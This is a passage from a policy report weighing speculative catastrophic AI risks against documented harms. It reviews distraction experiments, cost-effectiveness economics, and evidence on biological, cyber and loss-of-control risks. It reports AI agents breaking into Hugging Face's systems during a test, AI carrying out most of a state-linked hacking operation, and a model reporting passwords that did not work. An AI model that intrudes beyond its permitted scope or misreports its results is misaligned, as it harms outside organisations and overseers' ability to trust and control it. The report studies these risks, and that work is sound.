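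Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google was dealing with a present problem when it took an image generator offline in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would discourage talk of catastrophe. They concede that a company could cause some distraction if it talked only about abstract future systems and played down current harms.

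Their evidence on legislation is the most outdated. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A year after Newsom's veto, California passed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risk, and New York and members of Congress have moved in the same direction. Lawmakers still address present harms, as the 2025 federal law on sexual images made without consent shows, but they no longer avoid writing laws about future dangers.

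The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to defeat. The first premise requires all four effects, so it fails if any one is missing, whereas a critic of catastrophe talk needs only one that distracts people. None of the four is the simpler claim that attention is scarce, which is closest to what CDT Europe said about providers' capacities. Swoboda and colleagues address scarcity only under the second premise, where they reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum but allow that talk of extinction could cause "some" distraction in practice. Their example is a developer deciding whether to clean bias and toxic language out of its training data, which someone worried mainly about extinction might consider ineffective. That decision is about how to use staff time, and the developer could face it even if the public gave full attention to both problems.

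They conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. This fairly describes the evidence in January 2025, but it does not show that no distraction occurs.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public opinion appeared that April. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

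The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing quality would not differ between groups.

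Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

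| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
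| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many tests would look significant by chance.

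The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings for those risks would have fallen. They did not fall in six of the seven tests, and in the first experiment concern about immediate risks clearly rose. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and thought the two would have roughly equal impact.

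The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which critics can fairly cite. Its P value was below 0.01 before adjustment for multiple tests. That adjustment guards against false alarms but also makes real effects easier to miss, which matters when the conclusion is that there was no effect. The stronger reason to discount the drop is that it did not recur in the third experiment, whose figures imply a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement rather than one assigned at random.

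The design has limits that a larger sample would not remove. Participants read five headlines once and answered in the same survey, which is very different from following two years of news coverage. They rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. The control group read nothing, so the experiments compare reading about extinction with reading nothing about AI, while critics worry about editors printing a story on extinction instead of one on bias. The participants were also members of the public, who did not have to schedule committee time or divide a safety budget. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

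A much smaller survey had a similar result. Friedrich conducted it for *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, a four-week project for a course on AI governance in 2023. According to Häggström, Friedrich found that people who first read about extinction risk became more supportive of addressing present harms.

### Which messages move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question they saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. With ratings, people can score every message highly, but this method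 ranks the messages against each other, so one can gain only if another loses.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons scored modestly. People tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six.

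This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate risks dominate public concern. A theme that so few people find compelling is unlikely to draw much public support away from the others. But the ranking doesn't consistently place present harms above future ones. Inequality, the theme closest to the discrimination that CDT Europe wanted providers to work on, also did badly. The top theme, jobs, is partly a prediction, and weapons, which critics call speculative, did better than inequality. These results would be little help to an advocate for people rejected by a biased hiring tool.

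They also don't show which risks are largest, or even which ones people think are largest. Someone may believe that extinction is possible and still see no point in signing a petition about it. Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to those jobs with politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

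The two lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, and their paper is a guide for campaigners who want rules against catastrophic risk. They recommend starting with nearer harms because they expect the benefits to spread. Public anger about chatbots that have harmed children, for instance, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and clearer liability, all of which would also help with more severe risks. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators might stop at an age limit for chatbots. If the benefits do spread, concern about present harms helps work on catastrophe, and people who fear catastrophe have a selfish reason to share that concern.

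### What happened after the warnings of 2023

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald looked outside the laboratory for evidence that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. Häggström relies on his results, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who focus on catastrophe. He compared the months before and after that spring's extinction warnings on four measures: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of researchers who study present harms, and grants to organisations that work on those harms. He also considered whether climate change had drawn attention from older environmental problems such as air pollution, but reached no firm answer.

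Most of his evidence went against the critics. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, election interference and workers' rights. Researchers known for their work on present harms gained followers at least as fast as before. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. The clearest evidence for the critics was Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risks concerned catastrophe and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to other issues.

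Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI by holding searches for AI constant. For ten of his 14 search topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic. It seemed to reduce searches for copyright and, very slightly, for "AI ethics".

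Grants are his only measure of resources. He listed awards from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. These totalled about $3.1 million in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023, so funding stayed roughly level, or fell slightly after inflation. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

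A comparison of searches before and after the warnings can't show what would have happened without them. ChatGPT came out a few months earlier and increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. If it would have raised searches for algorithmic bias by 60 percent on its own, and talk of extinction cut the rise to 40 percent, the chart would still go up despite losing a third of the growth. Grunewald's adjustment for general interest in AI helps, but he accepts that other causes could have affected both kinds of search. His data also covered a short period. A foundation that announced a grant in August 2023 had probably been preparing it for months, and developers' reporting on bias dropped in the second half of 2024, after his data ended.

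### Limited agendas

The critics' best reply is that the scarce resource is institutional attention, not public concern. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, a summit has a few sessions, and a drafting group has a few weeks to agree on a list. Time spent on one item is largely unavailable for others, so the order of items matters even if every voter cares about bias as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

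Some legislators clearly think their attention is limited. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a warning from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords' examples included cyberattacks and terrorist content as well as child sexual abuse material, so they would have separated immediate issues from other risks differently than CDT Europe did. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, makes a moderate version of the complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says that it takes long-term risks seriously, but objects when artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) gets "outsized attention" while existing models already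 need governing.

The EU's Code of Practice, with its four compulsory risks, is a good example of a limited agenda, but frightening headlines may have had little influence on the list. Hugging Face suspected that it followed large developers' existing safety frameworks. If so, the episode supports Nature's charge that companies have too much say over which risks count, and less newspaper talk of extinction would not solve that problem.

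Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, no longer believes it. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered whether talk of catastrophe distracts individuals and whether it distracts from present harms when groups compete to influence policy, and thought that neither had happened. Since Biden's 2023 executive order, he said, the camps working on catastrophe and on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is an experienced observer's judgement, and nobody seems to have tested it, for example by counting hearings on each subject before and after a public warning.

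Grunewald came to think that the dispute mattered less than it seemed. If people agreed on how large the risks were, he wrote, they would stop arguing about whether one distracts from another. He is right that a committee needs some view of the risks before it can decide which one deserves a hearing. But two people who agree about the risks could still disagree about whether a hearing on one takes attention from the other.

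## How to compare an uncertain catastrophe with a documented harm

A company that moves an engineer from bias audits to weapons tests makes a mistake only if the audits would have prevented more harm. The earlier example of a ten-month budget used invented weights to compare the two. A real comparison needs estimates of the harm each would prevent, and economists who study medicine and accident prevention have been making estimates of this kind for decades.

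### Lives lost to poor allocation

Tammy Tengs and John Graham published the best-known estimate of what poor allocation costs in a 1996 chapter, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*. The chapter built on *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995), which collected figures on 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States and divided the net cost of each by the years of life it saved. The median was $42,000 per year of life, but it varied widely by field, from $19,000 for medical treatment to $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

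One of the researchers gave examples in a report for NCPA, a free-market think tank. Heart transplants cost $158,000 per year of life saved, while controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. The money spent to save one year of life through emission controls would have saved about 34 through transplants.

Tengs and Graham had enough data on 185 measures to estimate that the country spent about $21.4 billion a year on them and that they averted about 56,700 deaths a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would avert about 60,000 more deaths a year.

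That figure came to be used in arguments over regulation. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objects that Graham encouraged people to read it as the number of Americans whom federal rules kill each year, a reading the data do not support. She also says the research depends on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. Counting years of life, for example, gives a 20-year-old's death more weight than a 70-year-old's.

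Nobody could do a similar study of AI safety yet. For a hiring audit, a researcher would need to know what the audit cost, how many applicants the tool wrongly rejected before and after it, and how bad each rejection was. If a €60,000 audit prevented 200 wrongful rejections, each would have cost €300 to prevent. But full audits have no standard public price, and companies rarely publish how many people their tools rejected by mistake. Records of AI incidents include only reported cases, not the number of people exposed.

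AI harms also have no common unit of measurement. Tengs and Graham compared interventions that all prevent early death, whereas an AI developer has to compare a lost job offer, a leaked medical record and a faked sexual image with a small chance of a pandemic.

Rarity alone would not rule out such a study. The estimate that the phosphorus controls saved at most one life a decade had to come from a model of how radiation causes harm, because no one could detect so small an effect by counting deaths. AI researchers have no comparably tested model of how a language model's abilities lead to deaths.

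### The expected-value test

Suppose a sum of money would prevent documented harm worth *H*. If the developer spends it on a possible catastrophe instead, it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by Δ*p*. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, spending on it prevents more harm on average when

Δ*p* × *L* > *H*.

For example, €1 million might prevent €3 million of documented harm. The same €1 million would prevent an equal expected loss if it lowered the probability of a €1 trillion catastrophe by 3 in a million, since 0.000003 × €1 trillion is €3 million. The larger the potential loss, the smaller the required reduction in probability.

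| Loss from the catastrophe | Fall in probability that matches €3 million of documented harm |
|---|---|
| €10 billion | 3 in 10,000 |
| €1 trillion | 3 in 1 million |
| €100 trillion | 3 in 100 million |

The test depends on how much the spending lowers the probability of a catastrophe, which people often confuse with the probability itself. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening but nobody knows how to make it less likely, spending €1 million on it is a poor use of the money. The same sum is well spent on a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance if it removes a tenth of the risk. For a loss of €1 trillion, that reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth €10 million.

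A project's chance of success also matters. If a research project has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 5 in 100,000, the average reduction is 5 in a million, and the project passes. Spillover and diminishing returns affect the answer as they did in the ten-month budget.

However, a fall of 3 in a million is far too small to observe. Someone who already favours weapons testing can assume a fall of 10 in a million, someone who favours bias audits can assume 1, and no measurement will show which is right. The test is still useful because they have to state the number they disagree about.

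### The economists' case for spending more

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones argues that even a selfish society should spend heavily to reduce that risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

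Jones's baseline assumes a single 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years if nobody acts. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives future generations no weight. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then drew the uncertain assumptions at random from wide ranges, 10 million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

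Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year looks too high by the model's own values. With GDP at $85,000 per person, it comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years, while the fall in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of all ten. If the model counted the cost of all ten years, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the optimal spending in the baseline would be zero.

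Spending more than today could still be justified, because the result depends on how much the first billion dollars achieves. Jones's baseline implies that $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1.2 in 10 million, which is worth roughly $0.4 billion to the American population. If $1 billion of well-chosen research instead removed 1 percent of the reducible risk, it would be worth about $170 billion. Early work on a neglected problem may well be that productive, but Jones has no data on whether it is.

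*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first circulated in 2025) examines a more extreme future, in which AI can do all economically valuable work, takes over the main decisions and might wipe out humanity. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such an outcome.) A planner who wants the best for humanity chooses between this future and one in which humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year.

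In Growiec and Prettner's main case, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, a planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and risk aversion is 1.5 on the scale economists use. The planner accepts AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. When risk aversion is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption has a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can make up for much risk. When it is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent chance. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

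The 0.28 percent depends on an odd assumption about subsistence. The paper's formulas and results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which would mean someone could live on roughly a dollar a year. People would then have more than 99 percent of the benefit that consumption can give, so faster growth could add almost nothing. If the ratio were 47, which puts subsistence at about $1,000 a year, the same formulas would allow a risk of about 9 percent. The willingness to pay changes less, falling from 87.5 to about 75 percent of consumption.

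However, that payment is for removing the risk completely, and Growiec and Prettner do not model how much each extra euro of research would lower it. They support the claim of underinvestment with old figures for low global spending, such as $50 million on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Low spending suggests that good opportunities remain, but even a planner who would pay almost anything to avoid extinction should fund only research that helps.

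### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the numbers that such calculations start from. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

1. Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI.
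2. A reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the physics and the record of small impacts. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, for which nobody has such a theory.
3. A forecaster's judgement. This amounts to asking others to trust a guess.

Forecasters' estimates also differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records. Suppose estimates of the €1 trillion catastrophe differed in the same way, and €1 million would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. At 3 percent, the money lowers the probability by 3 in a million and prevents an expected loss of €3 million, the same as the documented harm. At 0.38 percent, it prevents an expected loss of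 only €380,000, and the bias audit prevents about eight times as much.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to believe their estimate of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate very rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

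Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that governments should be able to justify rules to the people those rules burden, and give restrictions on open models as an example. They warn of a modern Pascal's wager, in which a large enough loss justifies any policy, however weak the evidence for its probability. The expected-value test is open to this abuse because, if *L* is the loss from extinction and includes everyone who might ever live, even a tiny fall in probability outweighs all present harms.

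Capping *L* at losses to people alive today, as Jones does in his baseline, would limit the abuse but not remove the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures.

They aim the objection at public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. The objection therefore applies fully to the EU's Code, which tells providers what to assess, but less to a developer that uses its best guess to divide its own budget.

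A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, so governments should also check that their policies would work well if the risk were high. A regulator that declines to give a number still has to decide how to spend its money. In the example above, a regulator that puts €1 million into bias audits is acting as though the alternative would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 3 in a million.

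Another reader noted that even an accurate p(doom) would not show how much a measure changes the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. The risk without safety work is also unclear, because companies want controllable products and do some of that work anyway.

### What a model adds to existing danger

The fall in probability that a developer can achieve is limited by its model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of releasing an open model against both closed models and older technology, such as web search. Their framework, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes, has six steps:

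1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the model would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step sets an upper limit on what safeguards are worth. Suppose the chance of a €1 trillion biological attack is 10 in 100,000 with textbooks and the internet, and 12 in 100,000 once a new model is available. Perfect safeguards on the model can remove only the added 2 in 100,000, which is worth €20 million. Safeguards that remove a tenth of the added risk are worth €2 million. Applying the tenth to the full 12 in 100,000 would value them at €12 million, six times too much.

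Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and sexual images made without consent. Most of the studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk, so it could be large or small. CDT Europe cited this survey, among others, against the EU's first draft. The survey's 25 authors included people from CDT and Hugging Face, which both later criticized the draft, so these authors had both relevant expertise and a stake in the dispute.

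The fifth step matters because a capability can help defenders as well as attackers. A model that finds software flaws may make a company safer if its engineers run it first. Narayanan and Kapoor return to this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change employment slowly because organisations take time to adopt it. They recognize that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to do so, and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

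### Putting a price on a violated right

The *H* in the test is easier to measure than a catastrophe, but putting a value on it is harder than it seems. If a regulator prices a wrongful rejection by the wages the applicant lost, discrimination against cleaners counts for less than discrimination against lawyers. A price in euros can also hide who suffers. Harm worth €3 million spread thinly over a whole population is different from €3 million of harm to one small minority.

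Many people would go further and say that benefits to others can't justify violating someone's rights. A person rejected for a job because of her race has been wronged, and lowering a stranger's risk of dying in a pandemic doesn't compensate her. On this view, a developer should first meet its duties on discrimination and privacy, and use the expected-value test only to allocate the rest of its budget. Equality law works roughly this way, since an employer can't defend discrimination by pointing to the good it did with the money it saved.

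This view only partly supports the critics. People also have a right to life, and a developer that carelessly helps someone build a weapon violates that right. Rights also don't determine how much a company should spend on prevention once it meets its legal duties, since another month of auditing will nearly always find another problem.

Anyone who divides a limited budget between these harms therefore compares them, even without writing down a price. GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, says that anyone who chooses one charity over another is implicitly using moral weights. It publishes its own so that donors can change them. An AI developer could also publish its weights. Suppose an audit and weapons testing each cost €1 million. The audit prevents 300 wrongful rejections, and the testing prevents an expected loss of €3 million. The audit is better for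 anyone who thinks preventing one wrongful rejection is worth more than €10,000.

*Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 life-saving programmes and found that, within a broad range, the value placed on a life usually did not change the conclusion, because some programmes were so much more efficient than others. That value could also make little difference in AI when a filter is obviously good or a test is obviously useless. This is less likely in disputed cases, where the estimates of benefit are uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

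### Paying to find out

When the probability is this uncertain, the best use of the money may be to learn more about the risk. Suppose a government can prevent €300 million of harm by spending €100 million on documented harms. It could instead spend the money on a programme against a possible biological threat, which would prevent an expected €1 billion of harm if the threat is real and nothing if it isn't. The government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the threat is real. On that estimate, the programme would prevent €200 million of harm on average, so the documented harms should get the money.

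Now a research group offers to settle the question with a €2 million study. The study has a 20 percent chance of finding a real threat, in which case the government would switch to the programme and prevent €700 million more harm than it would have otherwise. On average, the study would therefore prevent an additional €140 million of harm. The same €2 million spent on documented harms would prevent €6 million.

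No study is certain to be right, and one with frequent errors would be worth less. A study is also worth nothing in this calculation if its result could not change the decision. If the government put the chance of a real threat at 1 in 1,000, the study would be worth €700,000 on average, and spending the money on reducing the documented harms would be the better choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor support such research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call reducing uncertainty "a first-rate policy goal" and favour resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from shocks) over drastic controls on AI. Their position is close to that of economists who want to spend more, at least for the next few million of spending. The two groups would probably still disagree about which research to fund. More forecasting tournaments look unpromising,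 since few participants changed their minds during the one in 2022. A trial like Active Site's, which measured whether novices could do laboratory work with a model's help, produces evidence that both sides can use.

The results of such a trial are useful to every developer, so no single developer has a good reason to pay the full cost. That supports Hugging Face's proposal for shared research.

### Why society's answer may not be a small developer's

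A particular small company may have little reason to spend anything on catastrophic risk, even if society should spend billions. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, asks what a whole society should pay to reduce the total risk. A company that tests its own model can reduce only the risk that this model adds, which may be close to zero. In Jones's model, a whole economy likewise should spend nothing if spending barely lowers the risk.

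The next table applies the test to three hypothetical developers. Each can spend €100,000 on dangerous-capability tests and act on the results, or spend it on reducing documented harms and prevent €300,000 of harm. The catastrophe would again cost €1 trillion.

| Developer | Probability its model adds | Share of this that the work removes | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, weak model | 1 in 1 billion | 50% | €500 |
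| Large company, leading closed model | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | €500,000 |
| Small team, highly capable open-weight model | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | €5 million |

The small company with the weak model should work on documented harms. The large company should do more testing, even though it has already run the most useful tests and another €100,000 therefore removes only 5 percent of the risk.

If every small developer reasons this way, the neglected risks add up, but the costs of testing would add up too. If 100,000 small companies like the first one all did the tests, they would spend €10 billion to prevent an expected loss of €50 million. A shared measure could be much more cost-effective, such as a filter that one laboratory builds into a base model that thousands of companies adapt.

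Society can also spend more on safety without making small developers pay much. Jones notes that AI companies' decisions affect many people besides their owners and customers, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Under such a tax, a company that trained a small model would pay little compared with one that trained a leading model. CDT Europe's worry about small developers is therefore relevant to who should do safety work and pay for it, but it doesn't show that society should do less of it.

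The small team with the highly capable model is the exception. Its work has the highest value in the table because nobody has tested the model yet and the model's ability to cause harm doesn't depend on the size of the team. Since nobody can recall an open model, the team has to test it before release and should be willing to hold it back if the results are bad.

Such a team could spend its whole budget on these tests and still be using the money well. If it can't afford them, the expected loss falls mostly on other people, which is a good reason for someone else to help pay or for the team to wait.

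The exception is narrow, because a release adds little risk if an equally capable open-weight model is already available. OLMo's developers made a similar argument about licences. A team can check this fairly cheaply by running the same published tests on both models. If its model does much better on virology or hacking, the team can no longer treat itself as an ordinary small developer.

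## What evidence has accumulated since 2024 on the disputed risks

CDT Europe and Hugging Face made their case against the speculative risks between late 2024 and March 2025, so their ranking is based on evidence about much older models than today's. The evidence on hacking and persuasion is now far stronger, but that on biological weapons is still hard to interpret. Some of the documented harms have also grown, and lawsuits have drawn attention to harm to people who confide in chatbots, which was not among the critics' main examples.

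### Biological weapons

Active Site's trial with 153 novices is the largest public test of whether language models help beginners do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

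The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The group with language models did better on less demanding measures. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the trial's five tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of that group reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task of this kind, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Analyses chosen after seeing the results deserve less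 trust than planned ones, but this one used much more of the data.

The same model gave an estimated 1.32-fold improvement for the three core tasks combined. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent, that improvement would give about 8.7 percent. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference would need about 2,000 people in each group and, at Active Site's cost per participant, would cost roughly $50 million. Nobody is likely to pay that, so a modest effect on beginners could remain in dispute for years.

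The trial may understate what current models can do. Its participants used mid-2025 models, which often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the models' safety classifiers were switched off, so an ordinary user would have received less help. The participants also worked with harmless material, and making a weapon would require further steps. Because the trial enrolled only novices, it provides no evidence about trained scientists.

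Results from knowledge tests are more alarming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they exceeded it by up to 60 percent. The trial suggests that beginners can't put much of this knowledge to use in the laboratory.

Leading developers tightened safeguards without waiting for the trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step as a precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The trial's range of results is too wide to rule out that risk.

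CDT Europe wrote in 2024 that it saw no clear evidence of a significant marginal risk from weapons. The main result can still reasonably be read that way for beginners using mid-2025 models. That reading is harder to defend as a reason to stop testing, because the best available estimate is now a small increase and models have improved since then.

### Cyberattack

The evidence has changed most for hacking, which Hugging Face had always considered better grounded than the other severe risks. In early 2024 the best models succeeded just over 10 percent of the time on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which are meant for someone with one to three years' experience. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years' experience.

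AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing in 2023. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The best known simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no staff defending them, so completing an attack does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

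Criminals and governments have also used AI in real attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Anthropic had records of what its model did, but it also sells AI for cyber defence and benefits when customers take the threat seriously. It acknowledged that the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

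By this report's definitions, AI-assisted hacking is now a documented harm. The recorded damage includes stolen data, extortion and cleanup costs, which are serious but far from mass casualties. CDT Europe grouped cyber offence with mass-casualty weapons when it doubted the evidence for both, but the two risks now need to be assessed separately.

Open-weight models have also reached a useful level of skill. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The same ability can help defenders, as the large number of valid reports at curl shows, but only if somebody has time to fix the flaws before an attacker uses them.

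### Loss of control

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had called loss of control speculative in 2024 and closer to science fiction in 2025.

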